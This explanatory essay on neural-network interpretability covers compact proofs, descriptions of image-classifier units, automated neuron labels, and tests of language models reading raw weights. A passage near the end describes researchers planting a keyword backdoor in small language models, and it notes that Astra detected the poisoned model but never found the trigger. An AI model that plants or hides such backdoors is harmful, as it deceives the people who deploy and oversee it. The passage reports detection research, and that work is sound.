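Yip and colleagues explain it as a way of estimating an area. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own starting point φ, and the starting points are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. Write θ for the frequency times a full turn divided by *p*. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches

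∫ max(0, cos(θ(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(θ*c* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

with the integral taken over one full turn. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs. The error depends on how unevenly the rectangles are spaced, which one can work out from the weights. The number of steps grows with the number of weights, without a separate calculation for each of the *p*² pairs.

The resulting guarantee is modest. Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if it puts the error below 100% of the correct value, and the bound applies to the neurons' output, not to the share of answers the network gets right. The proof still tests the account better than another good fit would, because it would fail if the neurons were not spaced as described.

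Many neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two numbers, so numbers that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the second one. The extra waves can therefore help where the main ones are weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these paired circles but doubted that they contributed much to the final answers. Yip and colleagues found that the second waves bring the logits of a supposed Pizza network closer to the Clock formula, which makes Pizza and Clock networks even harder to tell apart from their outputs.

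Proofs can also help to decide between accounts. Networks can learn to combine reorderings of a list as well as numbers, and one research team had concluded that they do this by multiplying matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up and concluded that they sort the reorderings into groups. Most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then turned the two accounts, and a fuller one of its own, into proofs of the networks' accuracy. The fuller account gave shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy. Comparing proofs in this way might also help to settle whether any network uses the Clock.

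Such comparisons are slow to set up. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks is that researchers have so far had to write them by hand.

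## A thousand-class image classifier described part by part

Modular addition can have a hundred classes or more, but one rule covers them all. ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, has a thousand classes, including jays, foxes, churches and trays, and no single rule covers them, because knowing how to recognise a jay doesn't help in recognising a tray.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed describing such networks piece by piece, starting with single units and the weights between them. After thousands of hours of this work, mainly on an ImageNet network called InceptionV1, they believed that most units could be understood. One example is a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels.

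### Windows above, wheels below

The car unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier units at several positions within a small patch of the image. Write *a*ᵤ(*q*) for the output of earlier unit *u* at position *q*, and *w*ᵤ(*q*) for the weight on it. Leaving out the constant, the car unit's output is

car = max(0, Σ *w*ᵤ(*q*) *a*ᵤ(*q*))

where the sum runs over all the earlier units and positions. A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the car unit when it is active at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Here are some invented weights for a patch with only three positions:

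| Position | Weight from the window unit | Weight from the wheel unit |
|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | +2 |

A car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so it scores 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car scores −2, which becomes 0, and a greenhouse with glass from top to bottom scores 1. Anyone who knows what the two earlier units detect can read "windows above wheels" from the weights. But someone must first have worked out those two units from earlier ones, and so on down to edges and patches of colour.

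Olah and colleagues tested simpler units much more thoroughly. Some units in an early layer respond to curves at a particular angle. Each receives positive weights all along the curve from detectors of shorter curves at a similar angle, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite angle. The researchers rotated photographs and drew artificial curves to check the responses. They also set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the unit, and the result behaved much like the original. Few descriptions of networks have passed such a demanding test, although many smaller weights remained unexplained. *Zoom In* has no comparable test for the car unit and no figure for how often "windows above wheels" predicts its output.

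### Units with several meanings

The next layer of InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, and has no separate car unit. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures generated to excite this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

Olah and colleagues call this sharing of units superposition, and think it saves space. Suppose a layer has four units and marks each kind of object by switching on two of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six kinds of object, as long as only one kind is present at a time. But each unit belongs to three pairs, so it has three meanings.

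An accurate description of a unit with several meanings has to list them, and the unit's weights are harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings. For example, a positive weight from a unit that responds to dogs and cars to a later unit might be there because of the dogs, the cars or both.

### Writing the phrases automatically

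Nobody can spend hours on every unit when, according to MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, one network can have hundreds of thousands. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built a program called MILAN that writes a phrase for each unit. It works as follows:

1. Find the 15 images that excite the unit most, and mark the regions that it responds to.
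2. Use a captioning network to suggest 50 phrases for what the regions have in common.
3. Score each phrase and keep the best.

The score of a phrase *d* for a set of regions *E* is

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d* | *E*) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with that phrase, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use it for an arbitrary unit. The second term favours specific phrases, because a word like "dog" is true of many units in an animal classifier and so gives little information about any of them.

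One unit in the study responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose "grass" has a probability of 0.10 for the unit's image regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.06 and 0.0005. An ordinary captioning program would choose "grass". MILAN takes the natural logarithm of the first probability and subtracts a fifth of the logarithm of the second. This gives −1.70 for "grass" and −1.29 for "grass near animals", so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase. Subtracting the whole of the second logarithm would also penalise common words such as "the" and produce broken English.

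Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units from seven networks to estimate these probabilities. *CoSy* (2024) describes the method as limited because it depends on descriptions collected for particular kinds of image.

MILAN's descriptions of networks left out of its training scored 0.31 to 0.38 for agreement with human descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match. An older method that picks labels from a fixed list scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN labelled one unit for brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and one for sea life as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues treat these comparisons as a sanity check and put more weight on whether the phrases are useful.

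The researchers' best test of whether the phrases were useful was to delete units based on them. They trained a ten-class network on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. When the test photographs had random class names in the corner, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photographs without this misleading text. Of the 1,024 units examined, 300 had MILAN phrases that mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, while choosing units in the same way without the phrases gained less than one point. The researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop deleting, and without that help the gain was 3.1 points. The phrases therefore identified units that contributed to the mistakes, but deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

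### Can a phrase predict what a unit does?

Fifteen images are weak evidence that a phrase describes a unit correctly. If a unit responds only to dogs and its phrase is "animals", all 15 images will fit the phrase, even though horses and cats leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, criticise most earlier human studies for checking phrases only against the inputs that produce the strongest responses. Using the phrase to predict the unit's response to each input, then comparing the predictions with the real responses, is a better test.

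In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units of a weaker language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a phrase for each unit, then used the phrase to predict the unit's responses to ten pieces of text. The phrase's score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 phrases that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. On average, a unit responded to only 64% of the words and expressions that fitted its phrase, and only 50% of those it responded to fitted the phrase. Within this group, phrases with higher scores were not more accurate.

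A bad phrase can get a high score because of how the ten texts were chosen. Five were chosen because they strongly activated the unit, and five were chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its phrase is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts reveals the mistake is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues also ran interchange tests to see whether the model uses the units as described. For example, while GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2023 is", they replace the value of a supposed "years" unit with its value from a sentence about 2000. If the unit carries the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks, swapping units chosen by their descriptive phrases worked about as well as swapping random ones, and they found no task where changing a single unit was enough.

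Some phrases were too vague to test properly. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' phrases contained the words "related to".

For image networks, Oikarinen and colleagues asked people whether a phrase fitted each image, and correlated their answers with the unit's responses. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when the phrase describes something rare. If 50 images in 50,000 show a lizard, raters with that error rate would wrongly report lizards in about 6,500 others. The researchers corrected for this by combining several ratings, and concentrated on the most informative images. These methods reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

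In a comparison of two image networks, the best descriptions were weighted lists such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which outperformed newer methods in which a language model writes a phrase. This makes sense if many units have several meanings, but a weighted list is longer than a phrase and harder to remember.

Some of the most impressive results for short phrases come from brains. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) wrote phrases for what excites and suppresses neurons in the visual system of macaques, then generated new images from the phrases. They used "digital twins", which are computer models of the neurons. In area V4, which responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture, the images for the exciting phrases drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random images did so for about 10%. This is strong evidence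 that what the phrases describe excites the neurons, but other things may excite them too.

### From units to a rule for each class

Even a perfect phrase for every unit would not explain how the units combine to produce a decision. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the last step of that process with a method called VisionLogic. In ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, 2,048 units feed directly into the thousand logits, and VisionLogic turns 1,944 of these units into yes-or-no conditions.

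To set a unit's threshold, the method finds the class to which the unit typically contributes most. It then takes the correctly classified images of that class in which no other unit contributes more. The threshold is the unit's lowest value among these images. For example, if those values are 3.1, 4.0 and 2.6, the condition is true whenever the unit reaches 2.6.

VisionLogic gives each class a list of all the conditions that were true for any of its training images, with the most frequent first. To classify a new image, it keeps only the classes whose lists include every condition that is true for the image, and chooses the one where those conditions have the best average rank. For example, if a photograph's three true conditions rank 1st, 2nd and 6th for "jay" and 2nd, 4th and 9th for "magpie", the averages are 3 and 5, so the answer is "jay". Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with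 the rule "beak and claw, therefore bird", but they classify by rank because such exact rules fit new images poorly.

They report that the method keeps most of the networks' ability to tell classes apart, citing a top-5 accuracy of over 80%. Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct class is among the five best candidates. The results for four networks were:

| Network | Conditions true per image | Conditions listed per class | Same answer as the network | Top-1 accuracy, rules (network) | Top-5 accuracy, rules (network) |
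|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9.5 | 567 | 62.2% | 57.8% (80.9%) | 78.1% (95.4%) |
| ConvNet | 33.8 | 825 | 72.1% | 67.3% (83.8%) | 81.5% (96.9%) |
| ViT | 42.6 | 1,077 | 70.5% | 65.0% (81.1%) | 78.4% (95.3%) |
| Swin | 53.6 | 1,227 | 69.7% | 64.6% (81.5%) | 80.9% (95.8%) |

Only two of the four networks pass 80%, and that figure is top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct even if its true class is ranked fifth. The rules' fidelity, shown in the fourth column, is 62% to 72%. Geng and colleagues calculate a "corrected" top-5 accuracy of 97.2% for ConvNet, slightly above the network's 96.9%. But the corrected figure leaves out the 16% of images whose true class the rules do not cover, while the network's figure includes them.

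A fidelity of 62% is still an achievement with a thousand classes, because always giving the same answer would match the network only about 0.1% of the time. The rules also reproduce some of the network's mistakes. For ResNet, they match the network on 62.2% of images but are right on only 57.8%, so both give the same wrong answer on at least 4.4% of images. That is at least 23% of the network's mistakes, compared with 10% for the promoter rules.

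The rules are long, however. In the Swin network, the average class has 1,227 of the 1,460 usable conditions in its rule. Most classes must therefore share most of their conditions and differ mainly in their order.

The conditions still have to be put into words. To find out what one means, Geng and colleagues cover part of an image with random noise and see whether the condition becomes false. They then check that this part alone, surrounded by noise, makes it true again. People look at several such regions and name what they share. One condition stood for the beaks of jays, vultures and kites. Another stood for both foxes' ears and church tops, which are all roughly triangular. The top-ranked condition for "church" responded to the whole building and stayed true when any single part was covered. An explanation based on this condition amounts to "it is a church because the church unit is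 on", which is short and correct but explains very little.

Much shorter rules are possible on smaller tasks. In their later NeuroLogic method, Geng and colleagues keep only the units that best separate each class from the others, then fit a decision tree to them. Someone must still supply suitable concepts to describe those units in words, and the researchers say that finding a general way to do this is an open problem.

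Exact rules are also possible in principle. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) records which units are on or off for each class and turns the patterns that never occur into algebraic equations. It gives the full working for a network that checks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network's input and hidden units, four in total, have 16 possible patterns, two of which occur when the answer is "yes". With 2,048 units, the number of possible patterns has 617 digits.

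### Two hundred birds in named concepts

Rules become much shorter if people choose the concepts before training. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, used photographs of 200 bird species. One network converts each photograph into 108 named attributes, such as "white belly". A second network identifies the species from the attributes, with a penalty during training that discourages it from using many of them. The researchers then turn its decisions into a logical formula for each species:

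- Black-billed cuckoo: grey legs and a brown crown.
- Red-winged blackbird: a black belly and a multicoloured wing pattern, but no white on the wings.
- Rhinoceros auklet: medium size (9 to 16 inches) and buff legs.

The formulas average 3.7 terms, and the networks are 93.0% accurate, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network. The reported fidelity is 99.9%, but if that figure treats each formula as a separate yes-or-no test, a formula that always gave "no" would score about 99.5%. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of a formula's "yes" results that are right with the share of the species' birds it identifies, so a formula that always gave "no" would score zero. Measured against the true species, the formulas' F1 scores averaged 95.2%.

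These formulas are short partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, keeping those that people had marked in at least half of that species' photographs. The second network's task is therefore close to looking up a row in a table of 200 species. Each formula also needs to separate its species only from the other 199. The formula for the black-billed cuckoo does not include its bill, and many birds outside the collection have grey legs and a brown crown.

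The first network, which processes the image, remains unexplained. A photograph often gives no scale, so it can hardly measure whether an auklet is 9 to 16 inches long. It may recognise the kind of bird and infer the size from that, in which case "medium size" in the formula partly means "looks like an auklet".

Repeating the training on different parts of the data also changed the formulas. The attributes used in five runs overlapped by only 36%. Each formula may be true of its own network, but the networks don't share a single formula for recognising a cuckoo.

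### How long would the whole account be?

Suppose each term in a formula fits a quarter of the species. Four terms then narrow 200 species down to about one, and five terms do the same for a thousand. Adding classes therefore barely lengthens each formula, but every new class needs its own.

The table gives estimated lengths for several accounts. The number of words per entry is a guess, and the reading times are based on 250 words a minute.

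| Account | Entries | Words per entry | Total words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for 200 birds | 748 terms | 3 | 2,200 | 9 minutes |
| Formulas for 1,000 classes, five terms each | 5,000 terms | 3 | 15,000 | 1 hour |
| A phrase for each of 3,904 units in ResNet-152 | 3,904 phrases | 5 | 19,500 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| VisionLogic's class lists for ResNet | 567,400 conditions | 1 | 567,400 | 38 hours |
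| VisionLogic's class lists for Swin | 1,226,540 conditions | 1 | 1.2 million | 82 hours |

The shorter accounts leave out a lot. The formulas start from attributes that another network has already recognised, and the phrases for units omit the weights between them. ResNet-50 has about two million weights in its last layer alone. The class lists need only one word per condition because they use code names, and a glossary for ResNet's 1,944 conditions would add about 10,000 words.

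### Would summaries of summaries help?

Summarising the classifier in layers makes the full account slightly longer but leaves much less to read for any one decision. The thousand classes can be put into a hundred groups of ten, and those groups into ten larger ones such as "birds" or "vehicles". One sentence for every class and group makes 1,110 sentences. A reader who wants to know why one photograph came out as "jay" compares ten sentences at each of the three levels, and so reads only 30.

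The full description of the classifier is still long. If the top ten sentences let a reader predict the large group perfectly, the reader would still have a hundred classes to choose from and would guess the right one 1% of the time. Adding the next hundred sentences would raise this to 10%. Narrowing the choice to a single class requires the thousand sentences at the bottom. Errors also build up on the way down. If the reader picks the right branch 90% of the time at each of the three levels, they reach the right class only 73% of the time.

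The network may not be organised like the encyclopedia either. In ResNet, a single unit responds to both animals' ears and pointed roofs, so deleting it could affect how the network recognises both foxes and churches. A reader would not expect this from separate summaries, one mentioning ears for animals and the other pointed roofs for buildings.

Summaries work well where the parts repeat. Olah and colleagues found a family of curve units whose pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the curve, so describing one unit and adding "the others do the same at different angles" covers the family with little loss. They found a similar pattern for dogs' heads, where one set of units handles heads facing left, a mirror-image set handles heads facing right, and later units respond to either. No such symmetry connects a jay with a magpie, so describing how the network recognises one covers little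 of how it recognises the other.

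## Language models that read raw weights and say what a network does

People spent thousands of hours describing the parts of InceptionV1. A language model could do this work much faster if it could read a network's weights and say in plain words what the network does. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues tried this at MIT with GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They use "weight-space programming" to mean having a general-purpose language model read, repair or write another network's weights directly, without training that network.

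Astra can reportedly tell from a network's weights what task the network learned. This is easier than telling how the network decides. "It plays Breakout" is only a description of the task, and a network can do a task in an unexpected way, like the one that told stars from moons by their location.

### What Astra read

Astra first read four networks that choose moves in simple video games on a 10 × 10 grid. It received about 17,000 weights for each as text, and had no tools and no list of candidate games. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the results of this and the other reading tests:

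| Networks | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four game players | Weights as text | Named all four games |
| Three generators of simple shapes | Weights as text | Named all three shapes, but drew filled shapes as outlines |
| Middle layers of three small language models | Programs for analysing the weights | Named the training language in 6 of 6 attempts and found exactly the right copying heads |
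| Pairs of language models, one of them sycophantic | Weights only | Wrong in 4 of 4 attempts |
| The same kind of pairs | Weights, and attention patterns on texts Astra wrote | Right for 3 of 3 pairs |

A copying head is an attention unit that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the head makes "B" more likely after "A" appears again. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests.

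Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the MIT post conflates two quite different methods. Astra worked from the printed numbers alone in the game and shape tests, but in the language-model tests it wrote Python programs to analyse them.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts the results by how well the researchers measured them. The strongest come from repairing and writing networks, where the researchers scored outcomes over many trials. The game and shape results amount to seven correct answers. Astra's answers about the training language had stated confidences of only 0.48 to 0.62, and random guessing would pick the sycophant in all three pairs one time in eight. Maier considers the copying heads the best part of the language-model reading test because the researchers could check them against measurements. He also credits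 the MIT team with releasing complete logs, which made this sorting possible.

### A picture in the first layer

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a person could name the games too. Each network has five inputs for every cell of the grid, and the prompt labelled them by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Each input has a weight to each of 32 units in the first layer. This means that 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights belong to a known place and a known kind of object. For each input, Goedecke calculates

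*H* = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₃₂²)

and colours the cell by the result. If there were only two units, a cell with weights 0.6 and −0.8 would get *H* = 1, and a cell with weights 0.03 and −0.04 would get 0.05. On the "agent" map for Breakout, the strong cells form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man they trace the corridors of the maze.

The map works because gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If no object of a given kind ever appears in a cell, that input is always 0 and its weights keep their small starting values. The map therefore shows where objects appeared during training, but much less about what the network does when they appear there.

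Goedecke was still impressed that Astra could do the sums without running any code. Eam and Skye (2026) found a similar ability in *What Did Astra See?*. They gave Astra the raw bytes of a picture as a list of numbers, without its width or height, and Astra guessed that the picture was probably the jack of spades.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the game test three times per network with Astra and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models got all 12 right but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so their answers do depend on the weights.

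To see whether the models read more than layout, the researchers trained networks on three games that were not in MIT's test:

- In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action to whack one.
- In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, Astra correctly described moving down past hazards to a moving target. It never noticed that the ship fires the hazards. It called the game Frogger, the name it had also given to the similar game Freeway in MIT's test.
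- In a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. One run out of three worked this out, reasoning that a player who never moves up or down must use those actions for something else.

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six, so it was reading the layout rather than guessing it. But it missed the rules someone would need to predict the network's moves, and nobody measured how often its descriptions make such predictions possible.

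Repeating a test many times can also change the conclusion. Willison (2026) reported success on the game test with a much smaller model in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Over 132 runs, Goworek and colleagues found that this model named the right game 38% of the time, compared with 15% when they shuffled the weights.

### Remembered maps and favourite answers

Kundu tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that play Atari games by reading the 128 bytes of the console's memory, and did not tell it what any byte holds. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It got Pong and Freeway right every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man.

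The language model first found the bytes with unusually large weights, then matched them to published lists, which it recalled, of what each byte holds in each game. In Breakout, for instance, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no list that fitted them. Kundu counts the first step as reading and the second as recall.

When Claude had no good match in memory, it often repeated the same answer. In all seven runs on the circle generator, it described the network as drawing handwritten digits, even though in one run it had detected a ring of varying size. It answered "English" in all 15 runs on small language models, although one model was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters.

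In another test, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to four networks that control simple machines, so that their shapes would not reveal their tasks. The new shape happened to match a well-known benchmark, Lunar Lander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then tried a different shape, but it matched another benchmark, and Claude answered with that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

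Claude got the other seven attempts at the second shape right, and those were the only ones in which it noticed that some inputs were unused. In one, it reasoned that the training method had started with the weights of different inputs exactly at right angles to each other. Training doesn't change an unused input's weights, so the weights of the unused inputs should still be at right angles. Claude counted six inputs whose weights had changed and, from memory, correctly named Acrobot, a task with six inputs.

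Claude did better when the answer was a structure in the weights. Using programs to analyse the weights, it found the measured copying head in all 15 runs. It also picked the sycophantic model from weights alone in all six attempts, a task Astra had failed, by calculating which model more strongly copies answer labels such as "A" or "B" from the question. Kundu had supplied the vocabulary needed for this calculation, and the six attempts covered only three pairs of models.

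### A classifier with its labels moved

The most relevant test for classifiers comes from Ahmed (2026), *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed trained small convolutional networks of about 125,000 weights on five collections of images, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, rounded to three decimals. Ahmed asked each question in a new session with no tools. The prompt described the layers but did not name the collection or its classes.

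One collection was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. In its usual order, the four vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and the six animals are outputs 2 to 7. Claude named CIFAR-10 for two networks trained on it, with 90% and 92% confidence. Its evidence was real: in each network, seven units in the last hidden layer have weights of one sign to all the vehicle outputs and the opposite sign to all the animal outputs.

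Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network. This changes only the order of the logits, and the accuracy was still 82.37%. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 now belonged together, but concluded that the groups matched the usual order.

| Output | True class after renumbering | Class in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
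| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. It noticed that "cat" and "dog" behaved like opposites, which makes sense because "dog" now meant ship, but it never suggested that the order of the classes might have changed. The group sizes were another clue. CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, so a group of four was much more likely to be the vehicles.

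Renumbering the outputs is a good test because a reader could name the original network's outputs correctly in two ways. It could follow the signals from the pixels and find that output 9 responds to trucks, or it could recognise CIFAR-10 and remember that output 9 is "truck". Both methods give the same answer until "truck" moves to output 7. In the clinic example, two different rules likewise sorted the patients identically as long as pulse and temperature varied together. Claude's names for the renumbered outputs followed the remembered order. It had acknowledged this limit when reading the original network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

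Shuffling the weights is less informative, because it destroys the evidence either kind of reader would use. When Ahmed shuffled the values within each layer's lists, the network's accuracy fell to 7.78%. Claude reported that the split between vehicles and animals was gone, but still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

### Trees described as a frog

Remembering the right names is harmless if the network really did learn from CIFAR-10. Ahmed also tried a network that sorts satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs, with 70% confidence in the type of image. Several of its findings about the weights were correct, but the names were not:

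| What Claude found | What is true of the network | Claude's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A "dark green" feature favours output 4 | The feature responds most to trees, and output 4 is "trees" | Frog |
| Outputs 1 and 3 are closely related | They are "building" and "road" | Cat and dog |
| A "blue" feature favours output 0 | The feature responds less to bluer images, and most to grassland and road | Bird |

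Claude also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks that classify photographs of fast food, which have the same number of inputs and outputs as CIFAR-10 networks. But shape was not the only influence, because for networks of the same shape that classify handwritten Japanese characters, Claude named MNIST, which is wrong but much closer.

Claude correctly inferred from the weights that the network trained on Japanese characters had not seen colour images. The network has separate inputs for red, green and blue, but in grey images all three have the same value, so training left the differences between their weights unchanged. The usual software draws each starting weight between −0.1925 and 0.1925, so no two can begin more than 0.385 apart, and Claude found no larger difference. However, two of the fast-food networks also stayed under this limit despite training on colour photographs, because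 they had trained so little.

Ahmed stopped training one network after three updates, and Claude correctly inferred that it had received about three. The network stores a running variance that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left, and some of the stored numbers were close to 0.729.

Like the heat maps and the unused inputs, these deductions rely on traces that training leaves in the weights. They help reconstruct what the network was trained on and for how long, but they do not explain how it turns an image into a decision. To explain that, a reader has to follow the middle layers, which Claude reported it had only sampled. In one session on a network that separates cats from dogs, Claude looked at 10 of 78 hidden units, found the evidence concentrated at the top of the image, and interpreted this as a sign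 of heads and ears. Across all 78 units, however, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, including the renumbering. The question in that test also invited Claude to name a well-known collection, which may have encouraged it to rely on memory. Perhaps no reader could follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. Ahmed also did not ask Claude to work out a network's output for a particular image, which would be the most direct test of whether it can follow the signals. The results do not rule out that Claude could trace a network with better tools, or that Astra would do better.

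### Brain and heart recordings

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) found the same reliance on memory with a much smaller classifier of EEGs (recordings of electrical activity in the brain), which has only 2,730 weights. Each network had learned one of three tasks, such as telling open eyes from closed eyes, and language models had to choose the right task from six candidates.

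Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right task in 22% of runs when it had all the weights and the names of the electrodes, and in none without the names. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 33%, but it also scored 29% on control networks that had learned no real task. Claude usually recognised the data set from the electrode layout and the recording speed, then chose that data set's best-known task regardless of the weights.

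Claude did far better when it could run a network on recordings. The researchers trained networks to classify heart recordings (ECGs) with a planted shortcut, such as electrical hum that appeared in 98% of the heart-attack recordings and 2% of the others. With 30 runs on practice data, Claude identified all three planted shortcuts and did not invent one for a control network that had none.

An intervention test supports these diagnoses. Before Claude edited the networks, the planted signal alone could change 75% to 91% of their heart-attack decisions, compared with at most 2% afterwards. "It relies on mains hum" is a short, useful description of a classifier's flaw, but it does not explain how the classifier recognises a heart attack.

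### Questions that the weights can answer

If Claude struggled because it had to do sums by hand, a model that can write programs should be able to calculate much more. WEBench, a benchmark from Stanford, lets models write programs. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), Astra could analyse small networks with its own programs and run each network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything.

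On the benchmark's "read" tasks, Astra passed all 40 instances in which the weights alone determine the answer. It also passed all 20 that supplied a statistical description of the inputs. It passed 65 of the 126 in which the answer depends on how the network behaves on real data that Astra could not see.

In the clinic network, suppose *t* and *p* can each be anything from 0 to 3. The largest possible value of *h* = max(0, 2*t* + *p* − 2) is then 7, when both are 3, and we can work that out without any patient data. One WEBench task is to find the same kind of maximum in a network with 12 inputs and six layers, along with an input that reaches it. But the share of next month's patients that the clinic network will classify as "ill" depends on who comes in, so we can't work it out from the weights alone.

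In all these tasks, Astra has to identify particular properties, not summarise how the network decides. A doctor who knows that *h* never exceeds 7 still doesn't know that the network adds temperature and pulse. The perfect score therefore shows that Astra can analyse weights precisely when asked a precise question. The researchers varied the difficulty to find where Astra began to fail, so the 52% on unseen data is not a general success rate. In the failures they analysed across the whole benchmark, Astra had relied on false assumptions without checking them, such as that a network was linear.

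A second benchmark, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), includes tasks closer to MIT's. It tests whether language models can identify what small networks have learned to do, find copying heads, and work out what extra training taught a model, all without running the networks. On the ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, but these scores come from only one or two runs per task.

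### Recovering a plan, and missing a hidden one

Goworek and colleagues obtained a complete description of one network from its weights. Astra had written this network to play Breakout, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Astra and Claude then each translated it back into an ordinary program. They could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The mechanism also fits in a sentence: "It works out which way the ball is moving, predicts the column where it will land, and moves the paddle there." The network ignores the bricks, which someone who knew only that it plays Breakout would probably not guess.

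This is better fidelity than Towell and Shavlik got from their promoter network, but Astra's network was never trained. Astra had designed each unit for a purpose, and the weights still followed that design. The other networks that the researchers translated successfully also came from language models. By contrast, nearly all the weights in a network trained to play Breakout were small non-zero values that followed no design.

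Finding a hidden behaviour is harder than recovering a plan that shapes the whole network. Goworek and colleagues poisoned small language models so that a secret keyword would make them write gibberish. They then gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned model as text, told it that one of the two was poisoned, and did not let it run code.

Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came only at the end. It never found the trigger keyword or described the gibberish. When the poison had been present throughout, Astra found that certain rare symbols showed signs of training in one model but not in the other, and wrongly identified them as the trigger. The symbols probably came from the gibberish.

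### Models trained to read networks

Another approach is to train a language model specifically to read a network's weights and describe what the network does. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and layout together determine what a network does with every possible input, so in principle the weights are enough. Much of the earlier work of this kind trained models to predict simpler things, such as a network's training settings or test performance.

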